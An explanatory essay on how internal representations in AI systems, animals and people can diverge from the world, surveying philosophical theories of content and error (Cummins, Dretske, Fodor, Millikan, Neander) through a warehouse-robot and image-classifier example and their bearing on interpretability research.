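# When an AI system's internal representations diverge from the world

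## Representations, their targets, and the ways they come apart

In artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience, a representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, correctly or incorrectly. A chess program stores the position on the board, and a car's navigation unit stores a network of roads. Both systems act on what they store, so a mismatch with the actual board or roads can lead to a bad move or a wrong turn. Such a mismatch is called a divergence. Some divergences are plain mistakes, but others are harder to classify because it is unclear what the state stood for, or whether it stood for anything.

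Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the puzzle of how one thing can stand for another back to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without taking the gold. In 1874 Franz Brentano made "direction toward an object" the distinguishing mark of everything mental. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or aboutness. It does not require an intention to do anything; a memory of a taxi has intentionality because it is about a taxi.

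The running example is a robot that fetches parts in a warehouse. It keeps a map with one row for each shelf. The row for shelf 7 gives its location as the north end of aisle 3 and its stock as bolts. When an order for bolts comes in, a planning routine looks up that row and drives the robot to aisle 3. A camera and an image-recognition program fill in the stock column as the robot passes the shelves.

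### Vehicle, content and referent

The vehicle is the state that does the representing. Egan (2014) describes it as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behavior. In the robot, it is a pattern of bits at some address in memory. The content is what the vehicle conveys about the world, in this case that shelf 7 holds bolts. One can think of it as the condition the world has to meet for the state to be correct. The referent is the thing or property that the representation picks out. Here, the referents are the steel shelf and bolts. A row can have content without a referent. If a clerk enters a part that no manufacturer ever made, the row still means something, and the robot will still search for the part.

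Only the vehicle has causal effects. The planning routine reacts to the bits and would react the same way if they stood for something else. But the content explains why the robot so often ends up in front of bolts, which the bits alone do not. Vehicle and content can also vary separately. A paper label and a row of bits can share a content, and the same bits can mean "bolts" in one program and "Tuesday" in another. Confusing vehicle and content causes trouble in practice. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the insides of AI models use the word "feature" both for a component of the model and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Which contents a model represents and which of its components carry them are separate research questions.

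A state carries information about something when the two vary together. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, treats this as the loosest of three conceptions of representation. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A more demanding conception requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format the system could use, and the most demanding requires that the system actually use it. The loosest conception leaves no room for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, but their visual states vary with the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so a measure of information does not detect the error.

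Machine-learning engineers mostly use the loose sense, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think they are right to, as long as nobody draws conclusions from it about how a model represents reality. Several philosophical accounts require more. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition on representing at all. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) has a similar condition, and also requires a target and downstream effects that depend on the content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. This dispute is about how to recognize a representation, so even someone who drops the criterion can agree that states with content are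 sometimes wrong.

The word BOLTS on a cardboard label is about bolts only because people read it that way. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from an interpreter. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without needing an interpreter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the common view that people's thoughts have original intentionality while their tools have only the derived kind. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he treats human beings as artifacts too, survival machines that natural selection built for genes, whose intentionality is as derived as a machine's. The robot's map can be wrong on either view, but the dispute bears on where the standard for judging it wrong comes from.

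### Content and target

An entry that lists bolts at shelf 7 is right or wrong only relative to what it is supposed to match. Cummins (1996) builds a theory of error on this point in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, beginning with a chess program. The program stores each board position as a matrix with a value for every square. Late in a game, it examines a sequence of three moves and needs to represent the position they would produce, P2. Instead, it builds a matrix for a different position, P3. Because P3 is a stalemate, the program rejects the sequence.

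The matrix represents P3 correctly, and at another point in the computation it might be exactly what the program needs. The error here is the mismatch between the matrix's content, P3, and its target, P2. A state's target is what it is there to represent on a given occasion, whatever it in fact represents. "Error lives in the gap between target and content," as Cummins puts it. Such a gap is possible only if different facts determine the two, because if a state's content also determined its target, they would always match.

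The job a representation does at a particular place in the system determines its target. Cummins illustrates this with a program variable named CURRENT_POSITION. The programmers designed the rest of the program to treat this variable's value as the current position, whatever that value is. Similarly, the planning routine reads the stock column of row 7 to find out what shelf 7 holds, so the target is whatever shelf 7 holds at the moment. The entry "bolts" supplies the content. In row 7, that entry is a claim that shelf 7 holds bolts, and in row 12 it would be a claim about shelf 12.

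Error and falsehood are different. Cummins describes a student who learns that people recognize letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same advantage extends to pronounceable non-words. The student remembers only the part about words. When an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student picks the answer that mentions only words. That answer is true, but it is a mistake because the target was the wider truth, which includes non-words. In planning, a false representation can be the right one. A robot working out what to do if aisle 3 were blocked needs to represent the aisle as blocked, even though it is open.

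A representation's target can also differ from its referent. In Cummins's example, a visual system's target is a person's left hand, but because a mirror is in view, the system produces a representation that refers to the right hand. If target and referent were the same thing, a representation could never refer to the wrong thing. In the warehouse, a row for shelf 7 that contains shelf 12's barcode refers to shelf 12, but its target is shelf 7.

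Cummins also holds that a representation gets its content by sharing the structure of what it represents, however the system uses it. Not everyone accepts this half of the theory. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, accepts the distinction between what a state should match and what it does match, and says that her own earlier work contained it. But she objects that a chess matrix fits any position under some rule of reading, so it has no definite content until one considers how the part of the system that reads it was designed to read it. Cummins resists because he thinks that defining content by use removes the gap between content and target that makes error possible. Millikan's point looks strong for stored codes, since the bits in row 7 mean bolts only under the robot's own codebook. Philosophers have long disputed what fixes content, but Cummins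 and Millikan both accept that representations have targets.

### States that come from training

An engineer designed the format of the robot's map, but nobody wrote the rule its camera program uses to recognize bolts. That program is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers feed in examples, such as photographs of bins labeled with the correct stock, and measure how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many times. Fine-tuning is a further, usually shorter round of training that starts from the existing weights and uses new examples, perhaps photographs from a second warehouse. When the trained network processes a photograph, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Landau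 and Keren note that in image networks the early layers may come to detect edges and the later ones parts of objects, without anyone having specified either. Researchers use probes to find out what information the activations carry. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a probe as a separate classifier, usually a very simple one, trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. If a probe can tell bolts from screws using only the activations, then the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it.

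### Forms of divergence

The row for shelf 7 can go wrong in several ways, and each calls for a different repair.

| Form | In the warehouse | What is out of step |
|---|---|---|
| False reading | The camera misreads a label on a shelf of nuts | The content misses the target from the start |
| Outdated state | Staff move the shelf | The world changes and takes the target with it; vehicle and content stay put |
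| Missing distinction | One code covers two bolt sizes | The available vehicles, and so the contents, are too coarse for the target |
| Unintended content | A state responds to red bins | The content concerns a different property from the target |
| Changed content | Retraining gives old numbers a new meaning | The content shifts while vehicle, world and target stay the same |
| No content of its own | Only the staff read the word "bolts" | The vehicle has no content or target for the robot |

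In a false reading, the robot's code has an entry for nuts, but the robot picks a different one. Checking the label again corrects the row. Cummins calls this kind of mistake an unforced error in the chapter *More about Error*. Similarly, a zoologist who knows all about voles may still mistake one for a mouse.

An outdated row was correct when the robot wrote it, and neither its bits nor their meaning has changed since. The row is now wrong because the location column is meant to give the shelf's current location, so its target changes each time someone moves the shelf. If the column were meant to record where shelf 7 stood last Monday, a later move would not make the row wrong. Divergence that builds up over time, whether through changes in the world like this one or through changes inside the system, is called drift.

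A missing distinction can cause a mistake even when everything in the row is true. Shelf 7 does hold bolts, but if the robot has a single code for 6-millimeter and 8-millimeter bolts, an order for the larger size can send it to a bin of the smaller. *More about Error* calls this a forced error. A system makes one when it uses a scheme R for some domain and applies an element r of that scheme to a target t, but R contains no element that represents t. Rereading the label will not help, because the robot has no code for the correct entry. Similarly, the Fahrenheit scale cannot represent ratios of temperature, and three colors are not enough to distinguish neighboring territories on some maps.

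How much a missing distinction matters doesn't depend only on how inaccurate it makes the map. A small error can kill someone picking mushrooms to eat, while a large error may do no harm if nothing depends on it. Greater accuracy can also take too much time. In an example from the same chapter, a field mouse does better with a quick recognition system that mistakes many crows for hawks than with a slow one that seldom errs. Cummins doesn't count the quick system's output as correct just because it serves the mouse well. That seems right, because anyone who equates accuracy with usefulness can no longer say that an inaccurate map was good enough for the job.

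Representations can acquire unintended content through training. Suppose that every training photograph of bolts showed a red bin. A network that detects red bins would then score as well as one that detects bolts, and further tests on similar photographs would not reveal the difference. If a supplier later delivers washers in a red bin, the robot writes "bolts" in row 7. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, discuss a close parallel, a network that supposedly represents the age of a face but may have learned to respond to wrinkles. It outputs "old" when shown a young face with painted wrinkles. In their view, it made no mistake "from its own perspective", because the wrinkles were there. If that is right, the camera network's state is true of the red bin, and the error arises when the planning routine treats that state as a sign of bolts. Only the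 resulting map entry is false. Theories of content try to settle whether the state means "red bin", "bolts", or "bolts or anything else in a red bin".

As an example of changed content, suppose the robot saves the camera network's activations for each shelf, and a small decoder turns them into part names when needed. Engineers then fine-tune the network and decoder together on a second warehouse's stock. The saved activations for shelf 7 are unchanged and the bolts have not moved, but the new decoder turns those activations into "brackets". Baker and colleagues compare a usable format to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. Here the decoder is the key, and fine-tuning changed it without updating the saved activations. Engineers can fix this by photographing the shelves again or keeping the old decoder.

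In the last case, the robot steers by coordinates alone, and the word "bolts" in row 7 only appears on a screen for the staff. If a clerk types "nuts" instead, the staff may go to the wrong shelf, but the robot drives exactly as before. Martínez makes the same observation about tree rings. An onlooker can tell a tree's age from them, but nothing in the tree uses them that way. The word has derived intentionality and can be wrong, but it is the staff's representation, so correcting it would not improve the robot's driving.

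### Meant by whom?

When engineers say that a state "is meant to" track bolts, they don't specify what determines its target. It could be the designer's purpose in building the state, the user's interpretation of it, or its function within the system, meaning what the parts that read it need from it in order to work. In a well-run warehouse, all three give the same target, so the question doesn't come up.

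Whether a representation is in error can depend on whether it is judged by the designers' intention, the users' reading, or its function within the system. Suppose the camera network has a state that switches on for red bins and lights a lamp marked BOLTS. The engineers trained it to detect bolts, but the order pickers have noticed that the lamp also comes on for screws, and they use it as a sign that a shelf holds small fasteners and needs the small cart. After a software update, the state does nothing except light the lamp. One morning shelf 7 holds a red bin of screws, and the lamp comes on. This is an error by the designers' intention but correct by the users' reading. By function within the robot it is neither, because no routine in the robot reads the state any more.

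If another update adds a routine that reads the state to choose a grip, and that grip requires the wide rim found on red bins, then the robot's own use of the state gives it a target, wide-rimmed bins. The state would then be wrong about a red bin without a rim, even one full of bolts, and neither the engineers nor the pickers would notice anything wrong with the lamp.

Dennett makes a related point with his "two-bitser", a vending machine's coin detector built to recognize American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa puts it into the same internal state as an American quarter. The balboa is now the right coin, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The machine works just as it did before, but people use it differently, and this changes which events count as mistakes. Inspecting its internal state alone would not reveal which events those are.

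Cummins holds that a system's design determines the target of a variable, which is whatever the rest of the program treats the variable as holding. He also warns that a gap between content and target is not the same as a gap between what a state means to the system and what it means to us. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya take the stricter view that a state is supposed to indicate something, for the system itself, only to the extent that the system could detect a wrong attribution. A person who takes white grains for salt can taste them and discover the mistake. By this test, a robot that weighs each bin and finds one too light to hold bolts can misrepresent things for itself, but a network that only turns photographs into labels cannot. The requirement explains how an error could matter inside a system, but it seems too strict as a general test. It implies that a robot that drove to the wrong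 shelf every day, with no means of finding out, would have made no mistake of its own.

Which standard to apply depends on why someone is asking. Predicting where the robot will go next requires knowing what the state does within the robot, while someone deciding whether to buy the robot cares about what the designers promised and what the pickers need. A claim that a system "misrepresents" something is therefore incomplete without specifying the standard.

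### Lying, misreading and hallucination

Suppose the map correctly lists bolts at shelf 7, but the robot tells the dispatcher that the shelf holds nuts. The robot's internal state matches the world, but its report doesn't match its internal state. Lying also involves a mismatch between report and internal state, but it requires more. On the standard definitions that Williams and colleagues set out, a liar asserts something false without believing it, and a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief. Whether any AI system has beliefs and intentions, or makes assertions, is controversial. Even if some do, a robot that misreads a label and accurately reports what its map says is neither lying nor deceiving, although its report is false.

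Some researchers hope to catch AI systems lying by comparing their outputs with their internal "beliefs", which they try to read with probes meant to detect whether a statement is true. According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the early probes generalized badly and that a state does not count as a belief unless the system uses it. Later experimenters responded by using better data sets and by altering the activations to see whether the outputs changed accordingly. But even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the mistake of the robot that misread the label, because the robot's report agrees with its internal state, and the mistake shows up only when they are compared with the shelf.

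A probe can also mislead the person who trained it. Baker and colleagues cite an image network that learned only to sort objects into categories. A simple probe could read an object's pose from the middle layers, though pose was a nuisance variable for the task. This shows that information about pose is available in the network, but not whether the network uses it. Landau and Keren report a mathematical proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlations between activations and a property of interest. If a researcher reads "tilted left" off such a network when the object is upright, the error may be in the researcher's interpretation rather than in the network.

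In philosophy, a hallucination presents something that is not there, while an illusion distorts something that is. Martínez cites hallucination as a reason why any theory of representation has to allow contents about things that do not exist. A robot that records a shelf 40 in a warehouse with 39 shelves would be hallucinating in this sense. Chatbot users apply the word more loosely, to almost any fluent statement that turns out to be false or made up. The same statement could appear because the model carries false content about the matter, because it carries no content about it and produces plausible words, or because it carries the right content but outputs something else.

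## What makes an internal state mistaken

The warehouse robot's codes mean what they do because an engineer wrote a codebook. Nobody wrote one for the states of a trained network or a brain, so something else must make a state mean "horse" rather than something broader. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have tried to explain this in purely physical terms, without appealing to an interpreter or anything else that already has content. The hardest part has been explaining how a state can be mistaken.

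### The disjunction problem

Causation is a natural place to begin. Smoke is a sign of fire because fires cause smoke, so perhaps a person's "horse" state is about horses because horses cause it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the simplest version of this idea the crude causal theory. Suppose that someone looks out of the window at night, sees a cow, and goes into the horse state, H. They seem to have made a mistake, but the theory implies that they have not:

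1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause H in this person, and so do cows at night.
3. Therefore H represents the property of being a horse or a cow at night.
4. An occurrence of H is mistaken only if the animal that caused it lacks the property that H represents.
5. The animal outside is a cow at night, so it has that property.
6. Therefore this occurrence of H is not mistaken.

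The same reasoning applies to any other supposed mistake. Whatever causes the mistake counts as one of the things H represents, so H can never be wrong. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, because the theory replaces the content "horse" with a disjunction, "horse or cow at night".

Someone might reject premise 2 because one cow on one dark night doesn't reliably cause anything. Cummins gives two replies in the chapter *Covariance II*. First, if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, there is always some type of situation in which that cow does reliably cause H. Second, some errors are reliable however we describe the circumstances, such as those of a person who mistakes every shrew for a mouse.

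A causal theorist has to separate the causes that fix a state's content from those that don't. Look-alikes are one kind of cause to exclude, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists three more for a "dog" state. Drugs or electrodes might trigger it. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs when no dog is present, and they aren't mistaken. Finally, a dog affects the brain only through light and a pattern on the retina, and that pattern causes the state as reliably as the dog does.

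In 1977 Dennis Stampe proposed that what an internal state represents depends only on what causes it under normal conditions. In good light and at close range, cows do not trigger H, the state that is supposed to mean "horse". Fodor objected that H might then mean "horse in good light at close range". He also saw no reason why the content H has in good light should carry over to the dark, where H has other causes. Stampe's proposal does not rule out that H represents the retinal pattern either, since the pattern is also present in good light.

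### Information and function

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the idea that a state M carries the information that p only if the probability of p given M is 1, assuming certain background conditions. If the doorbells in a neighborhood ring only when visitors press them, a ring carries the information that someone is at the door. In Dretske's example, people start making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels start ringing them, and a ring no longer carries that information.

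On this definition a state cannot carry false information, so Dretske explained error by distinguishing the learning period from what comes afterward. While a child is learning about dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger the state M, and this fixes M's content as "dog". If a fox later triggers M, M falsely represents the fox as a dog.

Fodor doubted that anyone could say where learning ends, but he also had an objection that applies even if it ends on a known date. Suppose a fox triggers M in the student the day after training. It would have triggered M during training too if it had appeared a day earlier, so we could just as well say that the student learned "dog or fox" and happened to see no foxes. We can't rule this out by saying that the teacher meant to teach "dog", because the teacher's intentions already have content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

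In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske added the idea that a state means whatever it has the function of indicating, even when it fails to perform that function. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating fuel, so when the tank is full of water, it misrepresents the tank as full of fuel.

Dretske took a natural example from certain marine bacteria that can live only where there is no oxygen. They carry tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward toward the north, so a bacterium that follows it northward swims down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed, so one moved to the North Atlantic swims up to the surface and dies.

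The magnet misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water if its function is to indicate that direction, but it worked perfectly if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought both descriptions were plausible and concluded that an organism this simple gives no clear case of error. He then imagined a more complex organism in which the magnet and a temperature sensor both feed a state R. R correlates with oxygen-free water but not with either cue alone. One could still say R means "this magnetic direction or that temperature". But if the organism can learn new cues, the list of alternatives can keep growing, and only the oxygen-free water remains constant.

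Barry Loewer pointed out that the list closes when the organism dies. In a companion chapter, *Covariance III*, Cummins raises the more serious objection that this solution doesn't depend on functions. Dretske excludes the nearby causes because R would not vary with them even in ideal conditions, which is a claim about correlation. The solution also helps to settle only how far away the represented thing is, not how many kinds of thing the content includes, so it doesn't help with mice and shrews, which are equally far from the perceiver.

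### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution does without learning periods and functions. In the version that the encyclopedia gives, a state H means "horse" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
2. If anything else causes H, it does so only because horses do, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. This dependence holds at a given time. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

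Horses cause the internal state H, and cows at night also cause it because they look like horses. If horses stopped causing H, cows would stop too. But if the person learned to tell cows from horses in the dark, cows would stop causing H and horses would still cause it. The cow connection therefore depends on the horse connection and not the reverse, so H means "horse" and is mistaken when a cow causes it. The same reasoning works for the question about Fido, which brings dogs to mind only because dogs can trigger the same state.

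Whether the dependence is one-sided depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. *Covariance II* makes this argument with mice and shrews, but it also applies to horses and cows. If the look of a horse no longer triggered H, neither horses nor cows would trigger it. But if a disease changed how horses look, cows at night would still trigger H. To get Fodor's result, we have to break the horse connection by stopping the look of a horse from triggering H, and the cow connection by changing how cows look. Cummins admits he has no decisive argument against writing those rules into the definition, but he doubts that the resulting definition would still explain anything.

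Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raised a different problem. An electrode can presumably trigger any brain state directly, whether or not horses can trigger it, so hardly any state would meet the second condition. It is also unclear why a cow's ability to cause a pattern of nerve firings should depend on a horse's ability to do so. The natural explanation is that the pattern means "horse" and the person mistakes the cow for a horse. But that assumes the pattern already has the meaning that the dependence was supposed to give it, and I see no good alternative explanation in the theory.

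### Frogs, bacteria and the history of a state

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Natural selection kept hearts because the pumping, unlike the noise, helped ancestral animals survive. Most teleosemanticists favor a theory of functions on which this history gives the heart the function of pumping, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. Teleosemantics similarly treats misrepresentation as a failure by something whose function involves representing. Its defenders disagree about whether the relevant functions belong to the mechanisms that use a state or to those that produce it.

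Millikan starts from the users of a representation, which she calls consumers. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkey alarm calls. Monkeys run into the trees at a leopard call, look up at an eagle call, and look down at a snake call. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive.

The standard example inside a single animal is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, for Millikan, the meaning of the frog's visual state depends on what had to be present on the past occasions when snapping helped preserve its prey-catching system. That was food, so the state means "frog food", and it is false when the frog snaps at black dots that an experimenter moves across a screen. Snapping need not have been reliable, as long as it caught food often enough.

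Karen Neander starts from the mechanism that produces the state. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutritional value, and natural selection cannot favor a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It favored visual systems that respond to small, dark, moving things, so on her account the state means "small, dark, moving thing". The black dot fits that description, so the frog makes no visual error, though it gets nothing to eat. The frog would make a visual error if something large and looming triggered the state. Frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus do snap at an experimenter's hand and even at their own limbs. Neander also explains why the state represents an object and not the pattern of light on the retina. The frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way around.

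The two theories disagree about the bacteria in the same way. According to Millikan, the parts of the bacterium that use the magnet need it to point toward less oxygen, so a southern bacterium in the North Atlantic misrepresents where to go. Under Neander's rule, the magnet would presumably represent the direction of the magnetic field, which is all it can respond to, and it would do so correctly even though the bacterium swims the wrong way and dies.

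Fodor used cases like the frog's to argue that natural selection doesn't determine what an internal state represents. If all the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond are flies, then snapping at small, dark, moving things is as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection favors a trait because of particular effects, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a sound. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog found its food by the food's appearance and survived because the food was nutritious. Both properties mattered, so Millikan and Neander each need a further rule to decide which one the frog's state represents.

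Millikan's and Neander's theories both have problems. Paul Pietroski imagined color-blind creatures called kimu, in which a mutation produces a state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which keeps them away from the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer predators in that direction, even if no living kimu has ever seen a predator. Millikan accepts this, but it is hard to reconcile with Pietroski's prediction that a kimu would walk into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag. Neander's theory gives the more natural content, "red". But it covers only perception, so it does not explain how anyone could think about hidden properties, such as being nutritious.

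In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argued that no informational or teleological theory gives mental states contents as precise as people assume they have. David Papineau accepts some of this imprecision for simple animals and thinks it is harmless. If he is right, the frog's state may have no single content, and there may be no fact about whether the dot fooled the frog.

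### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described an accident in a swamp that produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes home and talks philosophy, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. Swampman did not evolve and never learned anything, so his states have no content on a theory that ties content to history. On such a theory, if he sees a cow at night and says "horse", he has not made a mistake, because none of his states are about horses. Many people find this very hard to believe.

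Some teleosemanticists reply that the intuition about Swampman is unreliable. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, with a "gas gauge" that doesn't move as the "tank" fills. We might want to call the gauge broken, but nothing designed it to work. Millikan and Neander compare content to water. A liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup is not water, and content could likewise turn out to require a history. This position is consistent, but it is harder to hold for anyone who thinks Swampman would be conscious. If it seems to him that he is seeing something red, that experience is presumably about something.

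Nicholas Shea concedes more in his reply. Landau and Keren report that he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears. But Swampman then interacts with his surroundings, learns from the results, and settles into stable patterns of success and failure, which give his states functions and therefore content. On this view, seeming to see a cow on his first night is not a mistake, but seeming to see one months later could be. The odd verdict about Swampman therefore lasts only a short time, and content does not require an evolutionary history.

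Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya think a state's history is the wrong basis for calling it mistaken. They argue that this history lies outside the system, so it cannot affect what the system does now, and only an outside observer could use it to judge whether the state is correct. Teleosemanticists can answer that the history explains why the state exists and what counts as its failing, as it does for hearts. But if an error must be something the system could discover for itself, the standard for error has to be available inside the system.

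### Wrong predictions

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use expectations to judge whether an internal state is mistaken. A person who takes a rope for a snake expects that it could move and bite, and may change their mind when it does neither. To show how a machine could do this, they simulated a small network with one unit for salt and one for sugar. One kind of error unit responds when an expected property is missing, and another responds when an unexpected property appears. Both suppress the current interpretation, so the network stops classifying a white substance as salt if it does not taste salty.

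A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* by johnswentworth and Petersen (2025), a dialogue about interpreting neural networks, applies a similar test to the cow. Suppose the person in state H points a flashlight at the animal. If they confidently expected a horse, they were wrong. If they expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, H meant "horse or cow at night", and they were right. This directly answers the disjunction problem because the two candidate contents lead to different expectations. The test also works for Swampman, who would be as surprised by the cow as Davidson would be.

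But expectations have content too. Expecting brown fur involves a state that means "brown fur", and the disjunction problem arises again for that state. Comparing predicted and actual sensory signals numerically could stop the regress, but then it is no longer clear that the state is about an animal at all. Another commenter tentatively accepts this, suggesting that people have no beliefs directly about the world, only beliefs about how past and present observations bear on future ones. A failed prediction also does not show which state was mistaken. Someone who correctly identifies a horse but thinks that horses eat meat will also be surprised.

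### Errors that happen every time

Most of these theories determine a state's content from cases in which the state works properly. Cummins thinks this is their mistake. In the chapter *Use and Error*, he defines the use of a representation as its application to a target. When a use is correct, content and target are the same. A use theory therefore picks out, in physical terms, a class of cases that it treats as correct, and identifies the representation's content with its target in those cases. Cummins counts causal theories as use theories because they rely on successful detection, and teleosemantics because it relies on the past occasions that explain why a mechanism survived.

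It follows that a state cannot be wrong in the cases chosen to fix its content. It can occasionally be wrong in other cases, but it cannot be wrong every time, since it would then have no correct cases from which to get its content. Yet states that are always wrong seem possible. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives the example of color. Objects may lack the properties that our color experiences represent them as having. Those experiences would then be reliably wrong, and Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. The prediction-based account has difficulty too, since the experiences might never lead to a failed expectation.

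This argument only partly succeeds against teleosemantics. A rabbit's alarm state could be false nine times out of ten and still mean "dog", as long as the true alarms saved enough rabbits. But Millikan cannot allow a state that was false even on the occasions that explain its survival. A teleosemanticist might accept that limit and say that color experiences represent whatever property of surfaces made those experiences useful.

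This argument is why Cummins ties content to structure rather than use. Millikan replies that a representation could then count as correct even if the system fails when using it. Whether structure can determine content independently of use is a question for theories of resemblance.

### A "cat" state fires at a raccoon

Petersen, a philosopher, mentions an image classifier that mistakes a raccoon for a cat. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of hand-labeled photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits, none of which shows a raccoon. After training, a state C in one of the network's later layers pushes the output toward "cat". When a user submits a photograph of a raccoon at dusk, C fires and the network outputs "cat".

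On a history-based theory, training can play the role evolution plays for the frog. Weights that make C fire at dogs lead to wrong answers, so the training algorithm changes them, while weights that make it fire at cats tend to stay. So C responds as it does because responding that way improved the network's answers, much as hearts exist because they pump. Training differs from evolution in that it alters a single network rather than multiplying the successful members of a population. But many teleosemanticists already count learning as a source of functions, and Justin Garson has argued that selection can consist in keeping some things and not others, without copying any.

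It is less clear what training selects for. The algorithm has access only to pixels and labels, so training could have selected C for responding to cats, to whatever the labelers called a cat, or to a visual pattern common to the cat photographs. All three would have produced the same score. The frog example raises the same problem, but it is worse here because the training data included no raccoons, so the algorithm never corrected C for responding to one. If the engineers had included raccoons under their own label, training would have discouraged that response, and the case for calling it an error would be much stronger.

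A theory of original intentionality cannot rely on functions that come from someone's thoughts, and the labels came from people who were thinking about cats. C's content may therefore be partly derived from those people's thoughts. This matters to anyone who claims that the network means "cat" by itself, though it matters little to a user who wants animals identified correctly.

| Theory | What C means | Is C wrong about the raccoon? |
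|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Cat, raccoon at dusk, or anything else that triggers C | No |
| Dretske, 1981 | Cat, if only cats triggered C in training | Yes, unless Fodor is right that the network learned "cat or raccoon" |
| Dretske, 1986 | Either cat or a cat-like pattern of pixels, because C has only one route to cats | No definite answer |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Cat, if raccoons trigger C only because cats do | Yes, on that condition |
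| Consumer-based teleosemantics | Cat, or what labelers call a cat, since that made the output "cat" correct | Yes |
| Producer-based teleosemantics | The visual pattern that training made C respond to | No, if the raccoon shows that pattern |
| Shea's version | Whatever C's stable role in successful answers depended on, most plausibly cats | Yes |
| Content from structure, Cummins | Depends on the structure of the activation pattern; the target is the animal in the photograph | Yes, if the content is "cat" |
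| Prediction-based account | A visible pattern, since the classifier expects nothing further of a cat | No, by the classifier's own standard |

A few of these verdicts would change if the classifier were different. If it also had a microphone and kept learning new signs of cats, Dretske's 1986 theory would favor "cat". If it used C to predict the next frames of a video, it could detect its mistake when a ringed tail appeared. If it has no state for raccoons, the mistake is what Cummins calls a forced error, since no available state would have been correct. A copied network would get the same verdicts as the original because its weights come from the same training. Only a file of random numbers that happened to match those weights would be a Swampman.

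I find the consumer-based verdict the most useful for judging the classifier as a product, because under it the output "cat" counts as a claim about the animal. The producer-based verdict is more useful for repairing the classifier, because it points engineers to the visual pattern that cats and raccoons share. The crude causal theory doesn't help with either task, because it yields only a list of what triggers C.

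### Reading networks by correlation

johnswentworth and Petersen argue that researchers who interpret neural networks often rely on just such a list. To find a network's "horse" state, they look for an activation pattern that appears when, and only when, horses are involved. But if the network sometimes mistakes cows for horses, its real horse state won't fit that description. It will seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and a researcher may label it "horses and some cows" when the network has a single concept and makes mistakes with it. The dialogue's proposed remedy is to ask what training optimized the pattern for. johnswentworth is not committed to this answer, and offers it mainly to show that the problem can be tackled. Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to claims that large models are converging on one picture of reality. Those claims rest on showing that different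 models treat the same inputs as similar, which does not settle what any of their states represent.

Several commenters on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* doubt that past selection can explain what makes an internal state mistaken. One imagines a person who takes a cow for a horse at night, and supposes that none of the person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Nothing then selected against responding to a cow this way, and the response arose in the same way as the response to any particular horse. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. On this view, the response was a malfunction if it disappears when a friend says, "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns." This fits the way people correct each other, but it makes an error depend on what happens afterward, so a mistake that nobody ever corrects would not count as one.

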